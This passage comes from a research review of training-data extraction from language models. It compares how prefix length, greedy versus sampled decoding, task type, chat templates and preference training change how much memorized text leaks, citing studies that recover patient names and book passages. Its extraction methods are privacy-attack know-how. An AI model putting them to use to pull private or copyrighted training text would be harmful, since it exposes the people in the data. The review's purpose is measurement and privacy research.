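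The question-answering results are identical under all four methods, even when split by kind of match. This would be surprising with random sampling unless the model gave nearly all the probability to a single token at each step. Also, 15 matches per method are too few to detect a modest effect.

### Prefixes of 10 to 100 tokens

The team varied the prefix length using greedy decoding. They report no 100-token result for dialogue.

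| Task | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 12.25% | 20.68% | 22.33% | 29.66% |
| Medical dialogue | 6.28% | 7.76% | 8.27% | – |
| Sentiment classification | 1.37% | 1.18% | 0.80% | 1.39% |
| Question answering | 0.18% | 0.14% | 0.15% | 0.13% |

The summarization rate rose by 17 percentage points as prefix length increased tenfold, an average of about 5 points per doubling. The dialogue rate rose by only 2 points between 10 and 50 tokens, though the intervals for those two lengths do not overlap. The other two tasks show no trend.

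The summarization total hides an uneven pattern in exact copying:

| Kind of match in summarization | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1.74% | 7.07% | 4.23% | 10.61% |
| Paraphrase | 7.66% | 12.20% | 17.45% | 18.26% |
| Idea | 2.85% | 1.41% | 0.65% | 0.79% |

A fall from 707 verbatim cases to 423 is far too large to be chance. The sentiment rate also dips at 50 tokens and recovers at 100. In both tasks the 50-token figures come from the team's main experiment, so the other lengths may have been tested in a separate run or with slightly different settings. Zeng and colleagues do not comment on the dips. Verbatim copying was still six times as common with 100 tokens as with 10, but four uneven points cannot establish the shape of the curve.

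### Matches from the untuned model

The untuned T5 had never trained on these tasks in the team's experiment, yet it matched the summarization data in 13.98% of its outputs. The team subtracted this baseline in their main comparison:

| Task | Untuned T5 | Fine-tuned T5 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 13.98% | 22.33% | 8.35 |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% | 6.67 |
| Sentiment classification | 0.78% | 0.80% | 0.02 |
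| Question answering | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.07 |
| Translation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 |

By this measure, verbatim copying changed little in both summarization and dialogue. Fine-tuning added only 0.65 percentage points in summarization, and the rate in dialogue went from 0.03% to 0.02%.

Some of the news text may have been in T5's original training data. Repetition within the inputs is another likely source of matches. A Multi-News input joins several articles about one event, and a later article often repeats facts from the first, so a model that only restates its prompt could match a sentence in the hidden suffix.

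The team ran the untuned model only with greedy decoding and the standard prefix, so the decoding and prefix experiments do not subtract a baseline. Part of the decoding result still holds without one, because fine-tuning must have added less to the rates under untruncated sampling than under greedy decoding. For summarization, it added 8.35 points under greedy decoding. Under untruncated sampling the tuned model's whole rate was 5.82%, so fine-tuning could have added at most 5.82 points, even if the untuned model had matched nothing. For dialogue, the increase was 6.67 points under greedy decoding and at most 3.72 under untruncated sampling.

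In summarization, the totals for top-k and top-p sampling are above 8.35%, so the contribution of fine-tuning could have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

No similar argument supports the prefix result. A longer prefix gives any model more of the story to restate, so the untuned model's rate might have risen just as steeply. In dialogue, the baseline is small, but so is the effect. If the untuned model matched nothing with 10-token prefixes, fine-tuning contributed 6.28 points at that length and 6.67 at 50 tokens, a rise of only 0.39 points. If it matched 1.60% at both lengths, fine-tuning's contribution rose by the full 2 points.

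Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, added the missing step. They tested each training passage on the base model first and removed every memorized passage that it could already reproduce, leaving only memorization caused by fine-tuning. They used ordinary next-token training, greedy decoding and 50-token prefixes throughout, so their results do not show whether either effect survives task tuning. Applying the same filter at each prefix length and under each decoding method would answer the question that the T5 experiments leave open.

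### What counted as memorized

Short matches are more likely to be coincidences, and some of the published examples are doubtful. A question-answering model wrote that the Chargers "responded with a 1-yard TD run by RB LaDainian Tomlinson". The detector matched this to a training sentence in which the same player scored from 4 yards. Game reports contain many such sentences, and the yardage, the one distinctive detail, differs. In an example of idea reuse, a summarization model wrote that a man had been convicted of rape and seven counts of indecent assault. The matching training text describes someone who "is charged with one count of rape and one count of sexual assault".

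Other examples are convincing. One summarization model reproduced a photo caption about a rare blue lobster, including the name of the man who caught it, the science centre displaying it and the date.

Comparing each output with the whole pool of suffixes adds to the uncertainty. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) prompted models with text from private German hospital records and looked for the names of patients and other people. When they accepted only the name that belonged at that point in the record, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When they accepted any name in the collection, the counts were 1,940 before and 1,604 after. The untuned model had never seen these records, so its matches must have been common names or names copied from the prompt.

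Accidental matches probably inflated the T5 results much less, because 50 characters of text are harder to match by accident than a name. But patients describe similar symptoms in similar words, and nearly all of the dialogue model's matches were paraphrases. The increase over the untuned T5 could be partly because the model had learned to write like a patient or a doctor on the site. Running the same detector on patients' messages from the held-out test set would have helped distinguish this from memorization.

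### Why tasks might differ

Zeng and colleagues propose that a model memorizes more when its task requires more information from the input. A few words can be enough to tell whether a film review is positive, while a summary has to cover the main contents of the article.

They express the idea with a simplified model called sparse coding. Let the matrix $Z$ represent a text of $D$ tokens, with $d$ numbers for each token. The model assumes that the text comes from a smaller $k\times K$ matrix of hidden features, $X$:

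$$Z=UXV$$

The columns of $U$ are orthonormal, as are the rows of $V$, so the features can be recovered as $X=U^{\top}ZV^{\top}$. To compute a sentiment score $a^{\top}Xb$, which is a single number, from the text, a model has to learn only the vectors $Ua$ and $V^{\top}b$, which contain $d+D$ numbers. To produce a summary that conveys all of $X$, it must learn $U$ and $V$ themselves, which contain $dk+DK$ numbers. For example, if $d=768$, $D=512$ and $k=K=50$, the model must learn 1,280 numbers for the sentiment score and 64,000 for the summary.

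Zeng and colleagues add that someone who knows $U$ and $V$ can rebuild the original text from the output, since $Z=UXV$. This shows that a detailed summary reveals much about its input, but it is less clear why such a summary would make a model store particular inputs in its weights. $U$ and $V$ are the same for every text, so learning them teaches a model to condense text in general. Rebuilding a specific article still requires that article's features, which an attacker with only a short prefix does not have. They acknowledge that the theory does not extend fully to non-linear or large models.

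Their second piece of evidence is T5's attention, the weights that determine how much each input token influences each output token. The team plotted these weights for single samples and for averages of ten. The weights were spread across the input in summarization and dialogue, but concentrated on a few tokens in sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The untuned T5 showed similar patterns on the same tasks, so the team suggests that developers could inspect them before fine-tuning to predict which tasks carry more risk.

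This is a correlation across five tasks, judged from heatmaps. The 2025 survey by Xiong and colleagues misreports it, linking narrower attention to higher memorization, which is the opposite of what the T5 experiments found.

Several other experiments support the difference between tasks, whatever its cause:

- The team fine-tuned T5-base on clothing reviews from the rental company Rent the Runway, once to summarize the reviews and once to classify their sentiment. The summarization model memorized more, although both models had read the same reviews.
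- With GPT-Neo 125M in place of T5, fine-tuning raised the rate by 19.1 points in summarization and 5.3 in dialogue, but only 0.3 in sentiment classification.
- From 60 million to 3 billion parameters, larger T5 models memorized more in summarization and dialogue, but not in the other two tasks tested.
- Longer training raised the dialogue rate from 1.60% after one pass through the data to 8.27% after ten. The sentiment rate stayed between 0.78% and 0.80%.

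The clothing-review experiment matters most, because the other comparisons change the text along with the task. Changing the text alone can greatly affect how much a model memorizes. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on a million sequences from each of six collections, with the same training objective every time. The share memorized ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.59% for Enron emails, a 300-fold difference. Memorized passages usually shared much more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than similar passages that the model did not memorize. Such differences in the text could also explain much of the gap between, say, news articles and film reviews.

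Summarization and classification train the model to write different things, even when the inputs are identical. A summary often repeats names and phrases from the article, so a model that memorizes its target summaries could produce text that matches the articles without having memorized the articles themselves. This could not happen with a model trained to write labels such as "Positive". The team compared outputs only with inputs, so their results do not show whether the matches came from memorized articles or memorized summaries.

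A low rate can also result from the form of the output. A model that has learned to answer with a word or short phrase may stop before writing the 50 characters a match requires. Szep and colleagues saw a related problem in a model tuned to extract facts from pathology reports. When they prompted it to continue a report, it often answered in a structured data format instead. However, they found almost the same leakage from models trained with and without structured outputs, so the format may hide less than it appears to. The zero rates for translation are nearly uninformative because a short sentence may have fewer than 50 characters left after its first 15 tokens.

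In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, based on how hard the task is to learn. They trained small models to read fictional job applications and produce each applicant's "portal number", which an unstated rule determined from details in the application. They kept the applications the same and made the rule progressively harder, from a small lookup table to a complicated formula. The models soon learned the easy rule and had memorized almost nothing when they performed best on unseen data. They could not learn the harder rules, so they memorized each applicant's number instead.

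To check that the models were recalling the numbers, the team removed the application from the prompt, leaving only the instruction and the applicant's name and identifier. They also compared each model with one trained on the other half of the data. The memorized text here was the target output, whereas the T5 experiments looked for memorized inputs. The explanation loosely fits the T5 results, since a model can learn to work out the sentiment of a review but can't derive a doctor's exact reply from a patient's question. It does not explain why the patient's own words would leak.

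### Tests on larger models

T5-base is small by current standards, and later evidence from larger models is mixed. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples per dataset. They counted exact 20-token matches under greedy decoding, and the table averages their results for prefixes of 12, 16 and 20 tokens.

| Model | Question answering | Summarization | Following instructions |
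|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.71% | 12.59% | 14.30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.40% | 18.50% | 20.94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.80% | 26.50% | 29.70% |

Summarization again leads to more memorization than question answering, but by a factor of only about 1.3, compared with about 150 in the T5 experiments. The training objective is probably one reason for the difference. The loss that Slack and Al Moubayed describe covers every token in a sequence, so their models would have been trained to produce the questions and source passages as well as the answers. If so, the very low rate for question answering in T5 may depend on a form of training that many current models do not use. The larger models also memorized more in all three categories, whereas larger T5 models did not memorize more in question answering.

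Fine-tuning on medical question answering gives a result closer to T5's. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss on standard medical benchmarks and found little more exact copying than in the original models. But the fine-tuned models were much better at regenerating answer options that had been removed from a question, which a test for long exact matches alone would have missed.

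Szep and colleagues come closest to testing both effects in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on three tasks in which personal details appeared only in the inputs. The tasks were classifying synthetic financial documents, extracting facts from German pathology reports, and writing follow-up plans from German discharge summaries. The researchers then gave each model the text just before a person's name and checked whether it produced the name.

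In the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, extraction success generally rose logarithmically with prefix length, with the largest gains between 25 and 50 tokens. On the synthetic documents, the untuned model also improved as prefixes grew to 100 tokens, so part of the effect there does not come from fine-tuning. On the discharge summaries, the untuned model levelled off between 50 and 100 tokens and sometimes did worse with longer prefixes. This contrast with the fine-tuned model is better evidence than the T5 results that a prefix effect can come from task tuning, but very few names were recovered from the discharge summaries.

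The researchers also compared greedy decoding with 32 random samples per prefix at a temperature of 1. The table shows how many different names the models recovered from the discharge summaries before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | One greedy attempt | 32 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 37 → 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 5 | 77 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 7 | 101 → 58 |

Repeated sampling recovered many more names than greedy decoding, as it does with pre-trained models. But it recovered just as many from models that had never seen the records, and fine-tuning reduced the count in the two larger models. The extra names are therefore mostly lucky guesses or copies from the prompt. In their tests on student essays, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues guard against copying by starting the prompt after the previous appearance of the target name or number.

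The design also makes it hard to compare the methods on a single attempt. If the researchers added up successes over all 32 attempts, the fine-tuned 8B model averaged about seven correct names per sampled attempt, compared with eight for greedy decoding. That difference is too small to be evidence that greedy decoding works better. The choice of method should also matter less for short names, as it did for email addresses.

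Szep and colleagues did not find the task pattern seen in T5. Their classification model leaked the most names and their extraction model the fewest. The model that wrote follow-up plans fell in between. They conclude that the type of task does not directly determine this kind of memorization. But the classification data were synthetic, with repetitive names such as "John Doe", and the model recovered 10.0% of them before fine-tuning and 11.3% after. Most of the difference between the tasks was therefore present before fine-tuning.

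The fine-tuning method may also have kept the leakage low. Szep and colleagues used QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, and Wang and Li had found that LoRA left very little training text extractable from an empty prompt. Zeng and colleagues do not mention using LoRA or a similar method to train T5.

None of these later studies compared greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and untruncated sampling across several tasks. In the nearest recent work, Wang and Asokan fine-tuned Dream 7B, a diffusion model, on Enron messages without a separate task, and found that a higher temperature slightly reduced the number of email addresses recovered. For models tuned to a task, the evidence for how decoding methods rank still comes from two T5-base models, one that summarized news and one that answered patients.

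## Do the effects hold for chat models and ordinary prompts?

Longer prefixes expose more training text in the few chat models where researchers have measured the effect, but the clearest results come from tests that bypass the chat format. None of the studies described here compared decoding methods on a chat model. The one study that directly compared ordinary sentences with true prefixes used only pre-trained models, and the models reproduced far fewer long passages when prompted with ordinary sentences.

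### Why the standard test fits chat models poorly

The standard test relies on a pre-trained model continuing whatever text it receives. Developers turn such a model into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions (instruction tuning) and usually to write answers that people prefer (preference training). Given the first paragraph of a news story, a chat model may respond with a summary or a question about what the user wants. The test counts either response as a failure, even if the model has memorized the whole story. It also rejects a correct continuation if the model first writes "Here is the rest of the article", because the test compares the suffix with the first tokens of the output.

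Chat software also wraps each message in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These markers separate the prefix from the suffix, which came straight after it in the training data.

In their October 2026 study, Satvaty and colleagues tested three chat-tuned models with and without a template. For the exposure counts given earlier, they scored each suffix as a plain continuation, without the template. When they put the prefix inside a template, measured memorization fell substantially in every model and at every prefix length. Both tests used the same weights, so the drop cannot mean that the models had lost the text.

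The plain-text counts are the best evidence that the prefix effect persists after chat training. For Llama 3 8B, the number of exposed passages rose more than fivefold as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens. The team also tried putting a fixed instruction and a retrieved document before the prefix. With an unrelated document, the counts for Llama were 115, 394 and 673 at the three prefix lengths, close to those without an instruction. The figures for related documents are less reliable because all nine are identical to those from the experiment without the instruction, which suggests a copying error.

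Few users give a model a passage of training text to continue, as the extraction test does. Someone who pastes a long article into a chatbot already has the text and usually wants a summary or a correction. A test of ordinary use therefore needs prompts that contain no training text.

### Five kinds of prompt

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared such prompts with true prefixes. They used three pre-trained models whose complete training data is public:

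- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, trained on openly licensed English text from the Common Pile;
- DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on a mixture of Danish text (Dynaword) and Common Pile text;
- OLMo 3 32B, trained on Dolma 3, a mostly web-based collection of about 6 trillion tokens.

Each model generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens for each of five kinds of prompt. The first was only a start-of-document marker, and the second added one common word, such as "The". The third was an everyday sentence written by volunteers for a public collection. The fourth was a sentence from a source that resembled the model's training data but was not part of it. The fifth was the first 50 tokens of a training document. The team removed any sentence of the third or fourth kind that occurred in the training data.

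They then searched the whole training collection for each output. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from any training document, excluding repetitive loops.

| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
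| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| In-domain sentence | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Training prefix | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

True prefixes led to long matches more than ten times as often as everyday sentences, and about four to eight times as often as in-domain ones. Part of this gap may come from length, since the prefixes had 50 tokens and the sentences averaged only 11 to 15. The study tested only 50-token prefixes, so it cannot separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of real training text.

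Barmina and colleagues also express each comparison as a propensity score. If $f_o$ is the rate of copying under an ordinary prompt and $f_p$ is the rate under a training prefix, the score is

$$\frac{f_o}{f_o+f_p}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the two prompts lead to equal amounts of copying. For 50-token matches, the scores were 0.035 to 0.079 for everyday sentences and 0.109 to 0.220 for in-domain ones. With no prompt, Comma scored 0.565 and OLMo 3 scored 0.821. The score is a ratio, so two models with the same score can copy very different amounts.

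The high rates without a prompt come largely from boilerplate. On inspection, about half of Comma's longest matches involved licences or code. About 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code, and excluding them reduces its rate of long matches from 41.4% to 8.7%. Its rate with a prefix is 6.3% when code-like text is excluded. DFM Decoder copied little of the Common Pile without a prompt because it mostly wrote in Danish.

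Repetition in the training data does not fully explain these results. When the team counted only matches whose first 50 tokens occur once in the training data, it found them in 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs and 5.1% of its outputs from prefixes. Lee and colleagues also used an empty prompt in their GPT-2 study, so the amount of copying they found may be a poor guide to how much a model copies when it responds to a user.

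These results all come from pre-trained models, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying them to chat models without further tests. They chose their sentences to vary in similarity to the training data, not to represent what users type. A request that names a book and its author, for example, might lead to more copying than an everyday sentence.

They also describe an earlier study by Aerni and colleagues (2025) that did test chat models with harmless requests. Up to 15% of a model's output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. Fifty characters is about ten words, so many of these matches could be common phrases.

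### Ten attempts with the same prefix

The study also shows that repeated attempts can add little when the model must reproduce one particular passage. When prompted with prefixes from its training data, Comma gave the document's true next 50 tokens in 2.15% of its outputs. Over ten attempts per prefix, it produced those tokens at least once for 3.1% of the prefixes.

The successes were concentrated in a few prefixes, so far fewer prefixes worked at least once in ten attempts than the roughly 20% expected if each had the same 2.15% chance per attempt. Prefixes that worked at least once did so in 6.9 of the ten attempts on average. Only 26 of the 1,000 test passages occurred ten or more times in the training data, but they account for more than half of the successes.

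The sampling settings probably contributed. The team used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling at 0.95, which both favour likely tokens, so later attempts find less new text. They tried no other settings, so the result does not show how the decoding method affects extraction.

Repeated sampling found many more matches when a match with any training document counted. At least one of ten outputs contained a 50-token match for 35.9% of Comma's prefixes, 16.2% of in-domain sentences and 7.2% of everyday sentences. Even an ordinary prompt can therefore produce a long copied passage if enough people enter it, though usually not one anyone was looking for.

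### Is the text gone, or only harder to elicit?

Cooper notes that chat models rarely reproduce training text under the standard test. The template experiment showed that the prompt format accounts for some of the low rate. Comparisons with the pre-trained models behind them give further evidence that much of the text remains in the chat models.

Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, tested three families of chat models built on Meta's original Llama. They used greedy decoding and ROUGE-L, the measure of partial overlap described earlier. With ordinary prefixes, the chat models scored lower than Llama in 12 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of text. Instructions designed to elicit the passages often raised the chat models' scores above Llama's:

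| Model and text | Llama, prefix | Chat model, prefix | Chat model, designed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, code | 0.291 | 0.270 | 0.322 |
| Tulu, code | 0.291 | 0.274 | 0.359 |
| Alpaca, books | 0.208 | 0.131 | 0.221 |
| Tulu, books | 0.208 | 0.172 | 0.233 |

A low score with a prefix is therefore weak evidence that a chat model no longer retains a text. But the scores for books are not far above 0.18, the level that Xu and colleagues found for unrelated text, so the results for code are more convincing. The designed instructions may also have revealed some of the target's content, although the team limited how much of its wording they could repeat. Kassem and colleagues caution that their results do not show that chat models memorize more than pre-trained ones.

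Larger models provide stronger evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further fine-tuning can make aligned models reproduce text from books that they did not reproduce before. After this fine-tuning, the longest passage recovered from any of the three main models was more than 460 words. Before it, the longest match from GPT-4o, one of the three, was 26 words. The tested books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have retained the long passages from earlier training.

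The share of each book that the models retained is much less certain. The headline figures, which reach 85% to 90% of a book, count every match of five or more words. Cooper argues that such short matches can be coincidental or come from wording in the prompt. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the tested passage. Cooper still accepts the long passages as genuine extraction and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text.

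Liu and colleagues also break down their coverage by match length. In the experiments on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. One exception was GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

### Text from preference training

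Chat training also introduces new text, which may include conversations with users. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, studied what happens to this text in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method has three stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on examples of the task.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would.
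3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores. A penalty limits how far it can move from its starting point.

The team worked mainly with Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and about 6,500 synthetic Python programs. They counted an example as memorized if greedy decoding produced text within a 10% edit distance of the target and a control model that had not trained on the example did not. The match could begin anywhere in the output, so a response that opened with an introductory phrase could still count.

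The model memorized 319 of the ordinary code examples during the first fine-tuning stage. After reinforcement learning, 43% to 47% of these remained memorized, depending on the penalty's strength. The penalty had a larger effect on invented file paths that resembled personal information. The fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, this rate was unchanged with the strongest penalty and fell to 12.6% with the weakest. According to the paper's abstract, most memorized examples survive RLHF, but fewer than half of the ordinary code examples did.

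The final model memorized 0.9% of the code examples used only to train the reward model, compared with 17.6% when the team fine-tuned a model on them directly. This is probably because the final model never trains on the answers in the reward data and learns from them only through a numerical score. It does train on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, but it memorized fewer than 0.5% of them, even after 70 passes through the data.

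Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With one such method, Identity Preference Optimization, Google's Gemma 2B memorized 18.2% of the code examples and Gemma 7B memorized 19.5%. How much a model memorizes during preference training depends on the method, although the comparison with RLHF also involves different models.

These results distinguish two explanations for low extraction. The final model probably never learned the reward data in a form it could reproduce. In contrast, the model had memorized the examples that disappeared after reinforcement learning, and some may still be recoverable. The team used only greedy decoding, which would miss an example if reinforcement learning had changed enough of its tokens from most likely to second most likely.

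*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives another reason to expect less memorization of chat training data. Developers often exclude parts of the prompts from the training objective, much as the task-tuned T5 models learned to predict only their outputs. Earlier work found that text seen late in pre-training is easier to memorize, but the paper leaves open whether the same is true of chat training data, which models see even later.

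### Which claims have been tested on chat models

| Claim from pre-trained models | Evidence from chat models |
|---|---|
| Longer prefixes expose more text | Tested in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using plain text and prefixes of 32 to 128 tokens |
| Greedy decoding extracts more than random sampling in one attempt | Assumed |
| Top-k and top-p sampling extract more than untruncated sampling | Assumed |
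| Repeated sampling finds passages that greedy decoding misses | Assumed |

The study by Kassem and colleagues used prefixes of 66, 100 and 167 tokens, but the suffix also grew, from 134 to 333 tokens. On code, the scores for Tulu 7B fell from 0.298 to 0.276 and then 0.247 as the prefix grew. Because both lengths changed together, the fall does not show that longer prefixes extract less.

Some of the assumed claims rest partly on arithmetic that applies to any model that writes one token at a time. If a chat model has more than a 50% chance of producing a passage under untruncated sampling, greedy decoding must produce it. The arithmetic does not determine how many passages are that probable after a chat template, or how many contain a token that the model ranks second. If chat training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, the choice of decoding method could matter less than it does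 in pre-trained models.

Satvaty and colleagues' survey of memorization lists conversational agents among the subjects that need more research. For open models, the missing comparison would take little new work. The October 2026 study computed token probabilities for each suffix, with and without a template, using the same kind of calculation that Hayes and colleagues used to compare decoding methods. Researchers could apply the greedy, top-k and top-p rules to those probabilities at each prefix length, and run the same test on text that the models had never seen.
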